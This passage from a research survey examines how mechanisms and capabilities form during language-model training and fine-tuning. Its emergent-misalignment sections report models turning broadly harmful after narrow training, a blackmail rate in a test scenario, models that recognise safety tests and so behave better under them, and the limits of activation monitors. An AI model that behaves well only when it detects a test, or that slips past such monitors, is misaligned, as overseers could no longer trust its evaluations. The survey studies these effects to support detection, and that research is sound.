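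This makes the grammar result harder to interpret. The suppressed models may have weaker grammar because they lack syntactic attention, or because the strategy that replaced it is worse at grammar. The penalty also discourages attention to useful nearby words, regardless of their grammatical role. Penalising attention between unrelated words that are equally far apart would help separate these effects. The small advantage from 3,000 steps of suppression also disappeared with longer training.

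### Moving attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

Experiments that change training require new training runs, but two saved checkpoints are enough to test what was limiting a capability. Baherwani and colleagues did this with the repeated Pythia runs in which they had found that onsets varied widely between seeds.

For each capability, they took the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and the one just before it. An attention head's output is SV, where S contains its attention weights and V its values. They ran the later checkpoint on a prompt, recorded its attention weights S′, and ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt with S′V in place of SV. The values and all other weights still came from the earlier checkpoint.

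They first inserted one head's attention pattern at a time and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. Inserting the patterns of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the gain between the two checkpoints. When the task was to repeat a string, two of these heads had changed from roughly uniform attention to clear patterns, with one attending to the previous token and the other to the token to copy.

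This is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck at that point. Better attention patterns would not have helped if the earlier checkpoint had been unable to copy a token after attending to it, so its values and later layers must already have been nearly good enough. Inserting the same patterns into still earlier checkpoints would show when those parts became ready.

A bottleneck is only part of the cause of a capability, however. The values and later layers also had to develop, and if they had developed more slowly, they would have been the bottleneck. The inserted pattern also reflects changes elsewhere in the later model. A head's queries and keys depend on the outputs of all earlier layers, so its attention may have improved because an earlier head changed rather than because its own weights did.

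Choosing heads by their effect on the test prompt weakens the inference further. Suppose 200 heads have effects that vary randomly from prompt to prompt and average zero. On any one prompt, the 16 largest effects will average nearly two standard deviations above zero, so inserting these heads' patterns together will seem to help. On a new prompt, the same heads would have no effect on average. The gains in Pythia are probably too large to be due to selection alone, but some of the 16 heads may matter only for the prompt used to select them.

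The researchers' own check is consistent with this. They selected the top 16 heads separately for different copying prompts in seven of the 410M runs. On average, two prompts shared about six heads, where chance would give one or two. The overlap ranged from ten heads in one run to two in another. Choosing the heads on one set of prompts and measuring the gain on another would be more convincing.

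They also excluded heads whose attention to the first token had increased at every position, because many of the highest-ranked heads were turning into attention sinks. This makes the remaining patterns easier to interpret, but it means the 16 heads are not simply the ones with the largest effects.

Models with more heads also learned attention patterns better, reaching a lower loss on both of Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks. The researchers suspect that extra heads help because each one is a separate chance to find a useful pattern. To separate the effect of extra heads from that of a wider model, they divided a fixed width of 128 dimensions among different numbers of heads. On a task where each output bit depends on three input bits, a model with 128 one-dimensional heads learned quickly, which fits this idea. On the coloured-cell task, the same division made learning much slower,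 probably because such small heads can't carry enough information about the rule.

### Capabilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal

A researcher looking for the cause of a capability may also be wrong about when the capability formed. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The training images showed large red, large blue and small red circles, each paired with a numerical description. The researchers then tested whether the models could generate small blue circles, which were absent from the training data.

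With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. The researchers then tried two other methods on the saved checkpoints. They added the component for "blue" to the model's internal representation of the prompt, or exaggerated the colour in the prompt itself, for example from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) in red, green and blue. Both methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000.

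To see what was missing at step 6,000, Park and colleagues took the module that turns the prompt into an internal representation from the final checkpoint and inserted it into earlier ones. In runs that eventually succeeded with ordinary prompts, this also worked from about step 6,000. The part of the model that generates the image could therefore already combine "small" and "blue", and the part that processes the prompt caused the delay. Someone looking for the cause of the visible improvement at step 8,000 would find changes in how the model processes prompts but miss the earlier development of the ability to generate the combination.

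Adding "blue" supplies some information, but neither method worked before about step 6,000, so a stronger signal was not enough by itself. The result also held to some extent for photographs of faces. A model trained without examples of women in hats did not learn to generate them from ordinary prompts in two million steps, but changing its internal representation could produce them. The accuracy of this method rose at around step 500,000.

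These are small models with a few simple concepts that the researchers chose in advance. In a language model, researchers would first have to find the right direction to add, and a failed attempt could mean either that the capability is absent or that they chose the wrong direction.

### Choosing an experiment

The exact claim determines which suitable experiment needs the least compute. In the table, M is the proposed mechanism, and the experiments near the top generally need the least compute.

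| Claim | Cheapest experiment that could refute it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on M now | Ablate M and matched controls at one checkpoint | Removing M does no more damage than removing the controls |
| The model can't do the task yet | Change its internal representation or exaggerate the prompt | It succeeds, and a random change of the same size does not work |
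| Only the lack of M holds the capability back at this point | Insert M from the next checkpoint, choosing its parts on other prompts | The score barely improves |
| M had to form first | Date both in the same run with closely spaced checkpoints | The capability clearly appears before M |
| Making M available earlier brings the capability forward | Train small models with M built in or favoured, and others with an unrelated change | The capability appears no earlier than in the controls |
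| The improvement is abrupt because several parts depend on each other | Clamp all parts but one during training | The remaining part still develops abruptly |
| The capability can't develop without M | Suppress M throughout training with several seeds | The capability develops anyway while M stays absent |

Passing a test that could have refuted the claim does not prove it. For example, if the capability develops while M is suppressed, the claim is false. But if the capability fails to develop, the reason may not be M's absence, because the suppression may have damaged something else or led the model to a different strategy.

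Researchers can often avoid training from scratch by using a *forked run*, in which they continue training several times from one saved checkpoint and vary a single factor. Starting from the last checkpoint before M appears avoids repeating the training up to that point. A few continuations that differ only in data order show how much the onset varies by chance.

The fork must come early enough, though. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which runs restarted early in training could end in quite different solutions, whereas runs restarted later tended to reach closely related ones, with low loss all along the straight line between their weights. They also cite work in which poor data caused permanent deficits if it came early in training but not if it came later. If suppressing M from step 50,000 has no effect, M may still have been essential at step 5,000.

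## Tracking internal change during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually continue training the model on a much smaller dataset. In *supervised fine-tuning* the model imitates example answers, and in *reinforcement learning* it produces its own answers and a grader rewards the good ones. The starting network already has mechanisms, so a new behaviour may appear because training built a new mechanism, strengthened an existing one, or changed when the model uses it.

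The internal changes are often small. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares sparse-autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning. Only 7 to 27% of them became more or less active, and a small fraction accounted for most of the total shift. Many researchers also limit the change on purpose with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it:

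$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α scales the update. With r = 1, the adapter can change the layer's output along only one direction, which gives researchers a single vector to track.

### The starting model as baseline

Probe results are compared with those from the starting model rather than an untrained network, because pretraining has already made many variables readable. A probe trained on the starting model and applied unchanged to later checkpoints shows whether fine-tuning has disturbed how the model encodes a variable. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint shows whether the information is still there.

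A second baseline is a copy of the starting model fine-tuned on harmless data of the same kind. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, trained four models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. They measured how far the activations moved along seven chosen directions. In two of the models, harmless training moved the activations 72% and 65% as far as dangerous training did. Without this control, a researcher could attribute all of the movement to the dangerous content.

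Even with a new baseline, CKA misses a constant shift in activations. If fine-tuning adds the same vector v to every activation, so that Y = X + 1vᵀ, centring removes v and the score is exactly 1 however large v is. Yet adding a constant vector can drastically change a model's behaviour. Researchers should therefore report the shift in mean activations alongside CKA. They should also run both models on the same text, because the models' own answers would differ.

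For ablation, researchers remove the same parts from both models. The three explanations predict different results:

| What training did | Expected in the starting model | Expected in the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Built a mechanism | Removing the parts does little damage | Removing them destroys the new behaviour |
| Strengthened a mechanism | Removing the parts damages a weaker form of the behaviour | Removing them does more damage |
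| Changed when it is used | A suitable prompt or intervention already produces the behaviour | The same parts act on different inputs |

### Entity tracking after fine-tuning

The best-known evidence that fine-tuned models reuse the base model's mechanisms comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024). In their task, each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F" and so on), and the model has to name what one of them contains. Guessing among the seven objects would give an accuracy of 0.14. In Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that does the task as well as the whole model. They then kept the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama and mean-ablated all the others.

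| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, Llama's 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic (without LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random circuits of the same size scored almost zero. The heads also kept their roles. Some detect the position of the right object in the text, others pass that position on, and a last group fetches the object. To find which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues used *cross-model activation patching*. They ran a fine-tuned model and Llama on the same prompt and copied the outputs of selected heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama. Copying the outputs of the fetching heads alone raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model, so the two models still use compatible formats.

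They conclude that fine-tuning enhances the existing mechanism. This describes the algorithm better than the heads that carry it out. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 0.16, but the original 72 heads account for only 0.06 or 0.07 of this. When they searched for circuits directly in Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads, including most of the original ones, so more than half of the enlarged circuit was new to the task. They compared only finished models, so the results don't show when the extra heads became part of the circuit.

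### Capabilities that fine-tuning masks

Fine-tuning can also make a capability seem to disappear. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small transformers whose original capability they knew. They built some directly from a program and trained others on artificial grammars. One model counted how often a certain letter occurred in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the fine-tuning data, the new letter occurred exactly q more times than the original one, where q was fixed.

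If the b's in the training strings always outnumber the a's by q = 2, the model can count three a's and answer "five b's" without learning to count b's. It fails when that difference changes. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an old capability a *wrapper*. Pruning a few weights or neurons often removed the wrapper and restored the original behaviour. A linear probe could still recover the original answers, and a few steps of further training on the old task brought the capability back.

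The quick recovery is stronger evidence than the probe, since a probe may read information that the model no longer uses. The recovery test needs a control model that never had the capability, to show that the task isn't just quick to learn. The main experiments also use tasks designed to allow a shortcut through the old capability. Jain and colleagues found similar results in language models trained on simple children's stories, but these models are very different from the ones that developers release.

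### New attention heads in reasoning training

*Thinking Sparks!* provides evidence that training also adds components. The study trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on worked solutions to mathematics problems and searched for a circuit every 100 steps. The later circuits contained many attention heads that were absent from the starting model's circuit. About half of them had appeared by step 100, and most remained until the end of training.

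The pattern was different under *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each problem and favours those that score above the group's average. Heads entered and left the circuit, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Only a small set remained at the final checkpoint. The study describes this as a search in which training tries out heads and drops those that don't help. The correlation with reward fits this description, but it would also arise if better and worse checkpoints produced different kinds of answer.

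The search keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring connections, so a head just below the cut-off in the starting model counts as "new" if its score rises slightly. The prompts also contrast the openings of the two models' answers, such as "To determine the molecular" and "Okay, so I have this problem". Some of the new heads may therefore produce the style of a reasoning model rather than its reasoning.

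The evidence that the circuits change is better than the evidence that the new heads are necessary for reasoning, because ablating those heads gave mixed results. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, removing the new heads lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing them raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%, a difference of four problems. Removing control heads sometimes lowered scores more than removing the new heads did. In the smaller model, removing heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced every score to zero.

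### Emergent misalignment

Reuse matters for safety when narrow training has broad effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called *emergent misalignment*. Presenting the same code as material for a security course largely removed the effect. The rate of harmful answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that Betley's team had fixed in advance.

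Most later studies use the eight questions. The model answers each one many times, and a second language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and about 50 or more for coherence. Like other pass-or-fail metrics, this one can make a gradual decline in alignment look sudden.

### Whether the direction turns abruptly

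Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) reduced the phenomenon to a single rank-1 adapter, so that they could follow one vector through training. If v_t is the vector at step t, its local change of course is

$$c_t = \cos\bigl(v_{t-k}-v_t,\; v_{t+k}-v_t\bigr)$$

where k is a small number of steps. On a straight path, the earlier and later points lie on opposite sides of v_t, so c_t is −1. It is 0 for a right-angled turn and 1 for a complete reversal. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Turner and colleagues found that training learns the misaligned direction within a narrow window of steps. The same paper reports a finding by Arnold and Lörch (2025) that behaviour changes substantially later than the peak in the size of the gradient. If so, the peak could serve as a warning.

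In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with k = 5. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The measure spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but they found no correlation between the spike and the rate of misaligned answers. In the later phases, the measure had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. They conclude that it doesn't reliably indicate when misalignment begins.

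This weakens the case for an abrupt turn as a general signature, but it doesn't refute the original result. The spike comes from a run with one rank-1 adapter, whereas the misalignment scores that Rao and colleagues cite for comparison come from their setup with larger adapters throughout the network. The measure is also ambiguous, because c_t can rise from −1 towards 0 without any turn. This happens when random variation between batches dominates two successive movements, which makes them nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. Rao and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving out very small movements.

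The study also shows how easy it is to misinterpret the data. At first, a few dozen safe examples seemed to realign the model and protect it against further training on risky answers. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again.

### Task, direction and behaviour in order

Models may learn the narrow task well before they become broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, each with over 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, models had reached an average of 93% of their final skill at writing insecure code (range 75% to 100%) by the last checkpoint before they differed significantly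 in misalignment from the secure-code copy.

Stopping early may therefore prevent much of the harm, but the measured delay depends on the test's sensitivity. A checkpoint with no statistically significant difference may already be slightly misaligned, and a larger test would detect the misalignment earlier in training. Schreiber and Goldstein also measured only behaviour, so their result doesn't show whether the internal change came early or late.

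Nghiem and colleagues measured both. Before fine-tuning, they found a direction for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, by contrasting the model's activations under opposite instructions. Every 10 training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far the average activation h̄ had moved along each direction d:

$$\Delta s^{(k)} = \bigl(\bar h^{(k)}-\bar h^{(0)}\bigr)\cdot d$$

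They then fitted a model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers and tested it on held-out datasets. It missed 4 of the 217 checkpoints with a rate above 6% and raised 5 false alarms on the other 251. With seven random directions in place of the traits, it missed 44%.

The monitor gave little advance warning. Among 24 runs that became misaligned, four triggered the alarm before the behaviour crossed 6%, 16 triggered it within the same 10-step interval, and four triggered it afterwards. The researchers fitted the monitor to predict behaviour at the current checkpoint, so the alarm should roughly coincide with the behaviour. A direction could begin to shift much earlier without triggering it.

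The monitor's calibration also depends on how the model is trained. When training updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, the activations made almost all of their eventual shift within 10 steps, and the monitor missed about 22% of misaligned checkpoints. It also failed on models that were already misaligned at the start.

### A persona from before fine-tuning

One explanation for the broad effect is that the model already represents a reckless or malicious speaker, and harmful examples strengthen that persona. To test this, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful. The differences in the residual stream between the two readings gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four topics. These subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, while random ones would overlap by 0.0008.

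Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while projecting this persona subspace out of its activations. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, and removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the persona to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. This is good evidence that the model had the relevant structure before the harmful training. However, removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the persona is what makes that behaviour generalise into broad misalignment.

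Nadaf also found that the first update on insecure code moved the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first update on the same code framed as educational. The difference was only about 7% of the effect the two updates shared, and ordinary chat data had a stronger effect than either. This early difference poorly predicted later behaviour, since after 375 steps the models trained on educational code gave more misaligned answers (4.5 to 8.0%) than those trained on insecure code (1.8 to 5.2%).

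Different kinds of harmful data may not share one persona direction. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) found very similar directions in models trained on different datasets, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a counterexample in Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct. When the direction found in a version trained on insecure code was deleted from a version trained on bad medical advice, the medical version became *more* misaligned. Deleting the medical version's own direction made it less misaligned. A monitor built on one kind of harmful data could therefore miss another.

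### What developers publish

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on incorrect advice. They ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much more active they became, then tested the top 1,000 by adding each one's direction to the model's activations. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

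The feature also detected changes that the behavioural test missed. In separate models fine-tuned on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers, the feature became more active when only 5% of the data was incorrect, whereas misaligned answers appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, although that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

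Wang and colleagues suggest using such features as an early-warning system. Their mixture experiments support greater sensitivity, but they vary the share of bad data rather than training time, so they don't show that the feature rises before the behaviour during a single run. The researchers also chose the feature knowing which behaviour they were looking for, a limitation they acknowledge.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) examines the model's internal representations of artificial or suspicious situations and the effect of suppressing them. A model might behave well in a safety test partly because it represents the scenario as a test. If its behaviour gets worse when researchers suppress that representation, but not when they suppress random directions of similar size, the original test result was too favourable. Repeating the comparison at several points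 in post-training would show whether the model was becoming better behaved or better at recognising tests.

### Grafting beliefs across checkpoints

Researchers can also move a change learned at one checkpoint into another. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, do this with beliefs. They write documents that describe invented facts, train the base model on them, and add the resulting weight change to the post-trained model:

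$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{post}} + \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{base}}$$

The usual alternative is to train the post-trained model on the documents directly. This also makes the model treat invented things as real even when the documents never mention them. The researchers measured this damage using both the model's answers and linear probes for whether a statement is true. The table gives averages for four versions of Qwen3-14B, in percentage points.

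| Measurement | Unmodified | Trained directly | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the intended inventions | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| Gap between real and other made-up things, from answers | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| The same gap, from probes | 30.0 | 9.7 | 18.6 |

The probes confirm that grafting does less damage, but they show the damage in a different place. Made-up things became more believable in the answers, while the probes mainly showed real things becoming less believable, so the answers alone would have given an incomplete account of what had changed.

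Nutter and colleagues also trained adapters at several stages of OLMo 3 32B's post-training and tested each one at the other stages. Only the adapter trained before post-training left the model's other beliefs largely intact at every later checkpoint. In the final Instruct model, the gap in answers between real and made-up things fell from 72.1 to 69.5 with that adapter and to between 41.8 and 48.7 with the others. This advantage may be partly due to the adapter having a weaker effect, because it also produced less of the intended behaviour (42.4 against 57.0 on a 100-point scale).

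Grafting a change onto a finished model does not show how post-training would affect that change. In one test, researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about good values before post-training. Its rate of blackmail in a test scenario was 0% after this training, but 32.5% after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which had largely undone the effect. Grafting the same change onto a finished model gave a rate of 0.2%, because the researchers added it after post-training.

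The method also transferred emergent misalignment. An adapter trained on bad medical advice in the base model had almost no effect on the post-trained model at normal strength (0.13% misaligned answers). At three times that strength, 15.8% of answers were misaligned, close to the 15.0% from training the post-trained model directly. The result shows that the harmful update can form without post-training. Nutter and colleagues infer that the base model already contains what it needs to generalise from narrow harmful data, but they measured the update's effect in the post-trained model, which may have supplied part of the persona that the update brings out.

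## What the order of events shows and does not show

Changing how a network trains is expensive, so most claims about what produced a capability rest on dates from saved checkpoints. The usual argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The mechanism formed between two checkpoints.
2. The capability appeared between the same two checkpoints.
3. Nothing else that changed in that interval explains the capability.
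4. Therefore, the mechanism's formation produced the capability.

Researchers measure the first two and often leave the third unstated. Bau Lab omits it when advising students on judging whether a circuit is necessary: "If it forms when the capability emerges, it's likely necessary". But a part can form when a capability emerges without being necessary for it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* found, for example, that removing the strongest induction head at the end of training did little harm, because other heads could do the same job.

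### How much a shared date is worth

A match in timing is better evidence when few other things change at the same time. Suppose a mechanism that produces a capability has a 90% chance of forming in the same interval as the capability, and 30% of unrelated mechanisms also form in that interval. A match then triples the odds that the two are linked. If only 1% of unrelated mechanisms form in the interval, a match multiplies the odds by 90.

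Early in Pythia's training, between steps 512 and 2,000, the first induction heads and many other features begin to form and the learning rate reaches its peak. Any of these changes could affect several capabilities at once. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a way to test whether the induction transition is such a common cause. Its training method, Hapax, masks parts of the loss so that the model gains little from copying. If other kinds of in-context learning still appear at the usual time in the 1- and 2.8-billion-parameter models, they do not depend on that transition.

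Widely spaced checkpoints can also make separate events appear to coincide. Bau Lab dates three steps in the assembly of the induction circuit to 1.5, 2.0 and 2.2 billion tokens, but Pythia's public checkpoints are too far apart to show that order. The order itself is odd because the connection between the two heads comes last. An induction head can't find the right key without that connection, so it can't have been working 200 million tokens earlier.

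The dates may differ because one measurement is more sensitive than the other. Suppose an internal signal grows from zero by 0.1 every 1,000 steps. A probe can detect the signal at a strength of 0.1, but the model's answer changes only when the signal reaches 1 and outweighs a competing one. The probe then detects the signal at step 1,000 and the answer changes at step 10,000, even though nothing new formed in between.

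Unequal thresholds don't explain every difference, though. Xu measured the gap between when a head's outputs begin to use more directions and when its attention pattern counts as formed. A stricter selectivity threshold should lengthen this gap. But previous-token heads had the strictest threshold and no gap, while first-token heads had the loosest threshold and the longest gap, two to four checkpoints.

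Finally, researchers can date only the mechanisms they measure. The Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied needed both a previous-token head and a copying head to repeat a string. Someone who had tracked only the copying head would have found that its timing perfectly matched that of the ability to repeat strings, but would have missed the role of the previous-token head.

### What a reversal can refute

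If a model has a capability by step 4,000, but the attention pattern that supposedly explains it is still at baseline at step 8,000, the pattern can't have caused the capability to first appear in that run. For example, Xu found induction heads but no attention sinks in OLMo 1B at 23 billion tokens, which rules out sinks as the cause of the first induction heads in that model.

A pattern that appears after a capability may still have improved it or replaced the mechanism that first produced it. The researcher also needs to be sure that the mechanism was absent earlier, rather than too weak to detect or present in another form. In OLMo 1B, some heads were already important before they had the attention pattern that Xu used to identify them. A single run in which the capability comes first can refute the claim that a mechanism *always* comes first, but not the claim that it usually does.

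### Three schedules in Pythia

Xun tried to order three events: when a variable becomes readable, when the model's answers reflect it, and when pushing activations along the probe's direction changes those answers. The study covers six Pythia sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. One family of templates contrasts answer formats, a second adds distracting cues, a third sets the answer against one the model already favours, and a fourth introduces related but wrong patterns.

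The model's answer score is the margin between the logit of the designated answer t* and that of its strongest competitor:

$$s(x) = z_{t^*}(x) - \max_{t \neq t^*} z_t(x)$$

Xun used the AUROC of this score to measure how much the answers reveal about the variable. For the steering test, Xun added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the model's activations and recorded the average change in s, written e. Random directions of the same length gave a mean effect μ and a standard deviation σ for comparison:

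$$z_e = \frac{e - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every size and checkpoint. The answers became informative much later. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect of steering was within two standard deviations of the random average. The table gives part of the data.

| Model | Answer AUROC, step 1,000 | Answer AUROC, step 143,000 | Steering z, step 1,000 | Steering z, step 2,000 | Steering z, step 143,000 |
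|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.647 | 0.711 | −1.81 | −0.57 | 0.97 |
| 2.8B | 0.534 | 0.968 | −2.68 | −2.48 | −0.56 |
| 6.9B | 0.569 | 0.896 | −1.88 | −0.55 | 0.45 |
| 12B | 0.524 | 0.909 | −0.12 | −2.43 | −0.56 |

Xun concludes that probes can read representations before those representations causally affect the model's behaviour. For safety, this would mean that a probe can be good for monitoring a model long before its direction is useful for controlling it.

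### Testing that reading

This sequence has no probe at step 0, so we can't tell whether training made the variable readable or the untrained network already passed it on from the prompt. The latter is a serious possibility with fixed templates, where a few tokens may reveal the label. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) shows that scores meant to reflect what a network has learned can be much the same for an untrained one.

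The last date is also missing, because no model had a significant steering effect at step 143,000. By this test the representations never became causal, so there is no delay to measure. The effect was most consistent at steps 1,000 and 2,000, when all 12 steering scores were negative and four were below −2. If the signs were random, the chance of all 12 being negative would be 1 in 4,096, although scores from the same model are not independent. The direction therefore seems to have pushed answers slightly the wrong way early in training. The only significant positive score, for the 12B model at step 8,000, is weaker evidence, because about two of the 48 scores should exceed two standard deviations by chance.

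These effects are also tiny. The largest in the study was 0.016 logits, enough to move a choice between two answers from 50% to 50.4%. Xun reports a noise floor for each model size, based on the typical effect of random directions, and treats smaller effects as unresolved. The floor was 0.0286 for the 6.9B model and 0.0328 for the 12B model, so none of the steering effects at these sizes reached it. The paper groups the 2.8B model with these two, but its floor was only 0.0118. For the two largest models, the data are too noisy to show whether a direction does nothing or has an effect of the size seen elsewhere.

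Xun argues that steering is weak because models represent the variable more and more strongly but their outputs depend on it less and less. The evidence is the ratio of the steering effect to C, the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction. In the 12B model, C grew from 0.038 to 2.16, and the ratio ended at about 0.1%. But with that growth in C, the ratio would fall from 5% to 0.1% even if the steering effect stayed constant at 0.002. The ratio also divides logits by activation units, so it isn't a true percentage.

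Because C grows during training, a push of fixed strength also becomes smaller relative to C. In the 12B model, an added vector of length 1 is 26 times the typical size at step 1,000 but less than half the typical size at the end. Xun found no effect at any of several strengths, so a weak push is a less likely explanation within that range. Scaling the push to C at each checkpoint would be a better test.

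A more basic problem is that Xun tested one direction per probe, and the best direction for reading a variable is often poor for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined conflicting instructions in Llama 3.1 8B, such as to answer in plain text and to answer in JSON. Steering with a direction that separated the cases well scored only 0.156, compared with a peak of 0.530 in the study's main steering test. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted linear probes to directions that strongly affect later computation, which improved steering by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma. The probes still detected the concepts almost as well.

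How the direction relates to the output seems to matter most for steering. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a measure of how well a concept lines up with the model's outputs predicted the maximum steering effect across 24 concept families, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. A failure to steer therefore doesn't rule out that the model uses the variable along another direction. Similarly, a refitted probe can often still read a variable after ablation has removed the original probe's direction.

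Xun registered two hypotheses before collecting the data, and the results for both were indeterminate. The estimated relation between onset and model size was 0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to 0.87. For training time, three model sizes showed a trend and three did not, and one of the three trends met the criterion by only six trillionths. About a third of the 191 test series moved backwards during training.

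Xun's claim about the order of events has weaker support than the count of "11 out of 11" suggests, because that count covers only test series whose events followed the standard order and so could hardly include an exception. A smaller replication on two OLMo 2 models gave a result in the same direction, but under a rule fixed in advance it could count only as weak evidence.

A large gap remains between probes and answers. Part of it may arise because the probe learns from labelled examples how best to read the activations, while the answer score uses only the logits of the designated answer and its strongest competitor on each prompt. Fitting a probe to the full set of output logits at each checkpoint would show how much of the gap this explains. If that probe also succeeds at step 1,000, the information reaches the output early, and the model later develops the ability to turn it into the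 right answer.

### Keeping what the model needs

Instead of pushing activations along a direction, researchers can remove most of an activation and see whether the model still behaves the same way. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, did this at eight checkpoints in each of seven language models, including three small Pythia models and OLMo 1B. They split each layer's activations into components and gave component i a weight zᵢ between 0 and 1. They then replaced the activation with

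$$\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i u_i v_i$$

where vᵢ is the component's direction, uᵢ its strength on the current input and b a constant. To choose the weights, they minimised the damage to a chosen target plus a penalty on the sum of the weights. One target was the activation itself. Another was what a trained linear map could read from it through the model's output layer, and a third was the model's actual predictions.

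| What the weights had to preserve | Components kept | Error in the activation | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.37 |
| What the linear map reads | 83.4% | 0.270 | 0.47 |
| The model's predictions | 6.6% | 0.959 | 0.80 |

An error of 1 is what one gets by replacing every activation with the average. The weights chosen to preserve predictions therefore produced activations that were almost that far from the originals, yet accuracy fell by less than a point. To explain this, Bernas and colleagues use an approximation for small changes:

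$$\text{change in predictions} \approx \tfrac12 \times \text{sensitivity} \times \text{squared error}$$

A squared error of 1 in a direction with a sensitivity of 0.1 changes the predictions by 0.05, ten times as much as the 0.005 change from a squared error of 100 in a direction with a sensitivity of 0.0001. So CKA can stay flat while behaviour changes, or fall while behaviour stays the same.

The contrast between 6.6% and 73.0% is inexact because Bernas and colleagues used the same penalty for every target, although activation errors and prediction changes are on different scales. The comparison with the linear map is fairer because both targets measure changes in predicted probabilities, and there the gap is even wider. But the smallest set also did the most damage, so part of the difference is a trade-off between size and accuracy. A simpler method, keeping the same number of the most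 active components, captured slightly more of the loss's sensitivity than the learned weights did.

Bernas and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't date the onset of anything, despite the "when" in its title. They didn't set a threshold for sufficiency or follow individual components from one checkpoint to the next. In the Pythia models, the intervention changed predictions more at later checkpoints, but in EuroBERT-210M, a multilingual model that fills in masked words, it changed them less. The effect may grow in Pythia partly because, early in training, the model mostly predicts common words regardless of the details of its activations, so the intervention has less to change.

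### Circuits for the probe and for the output

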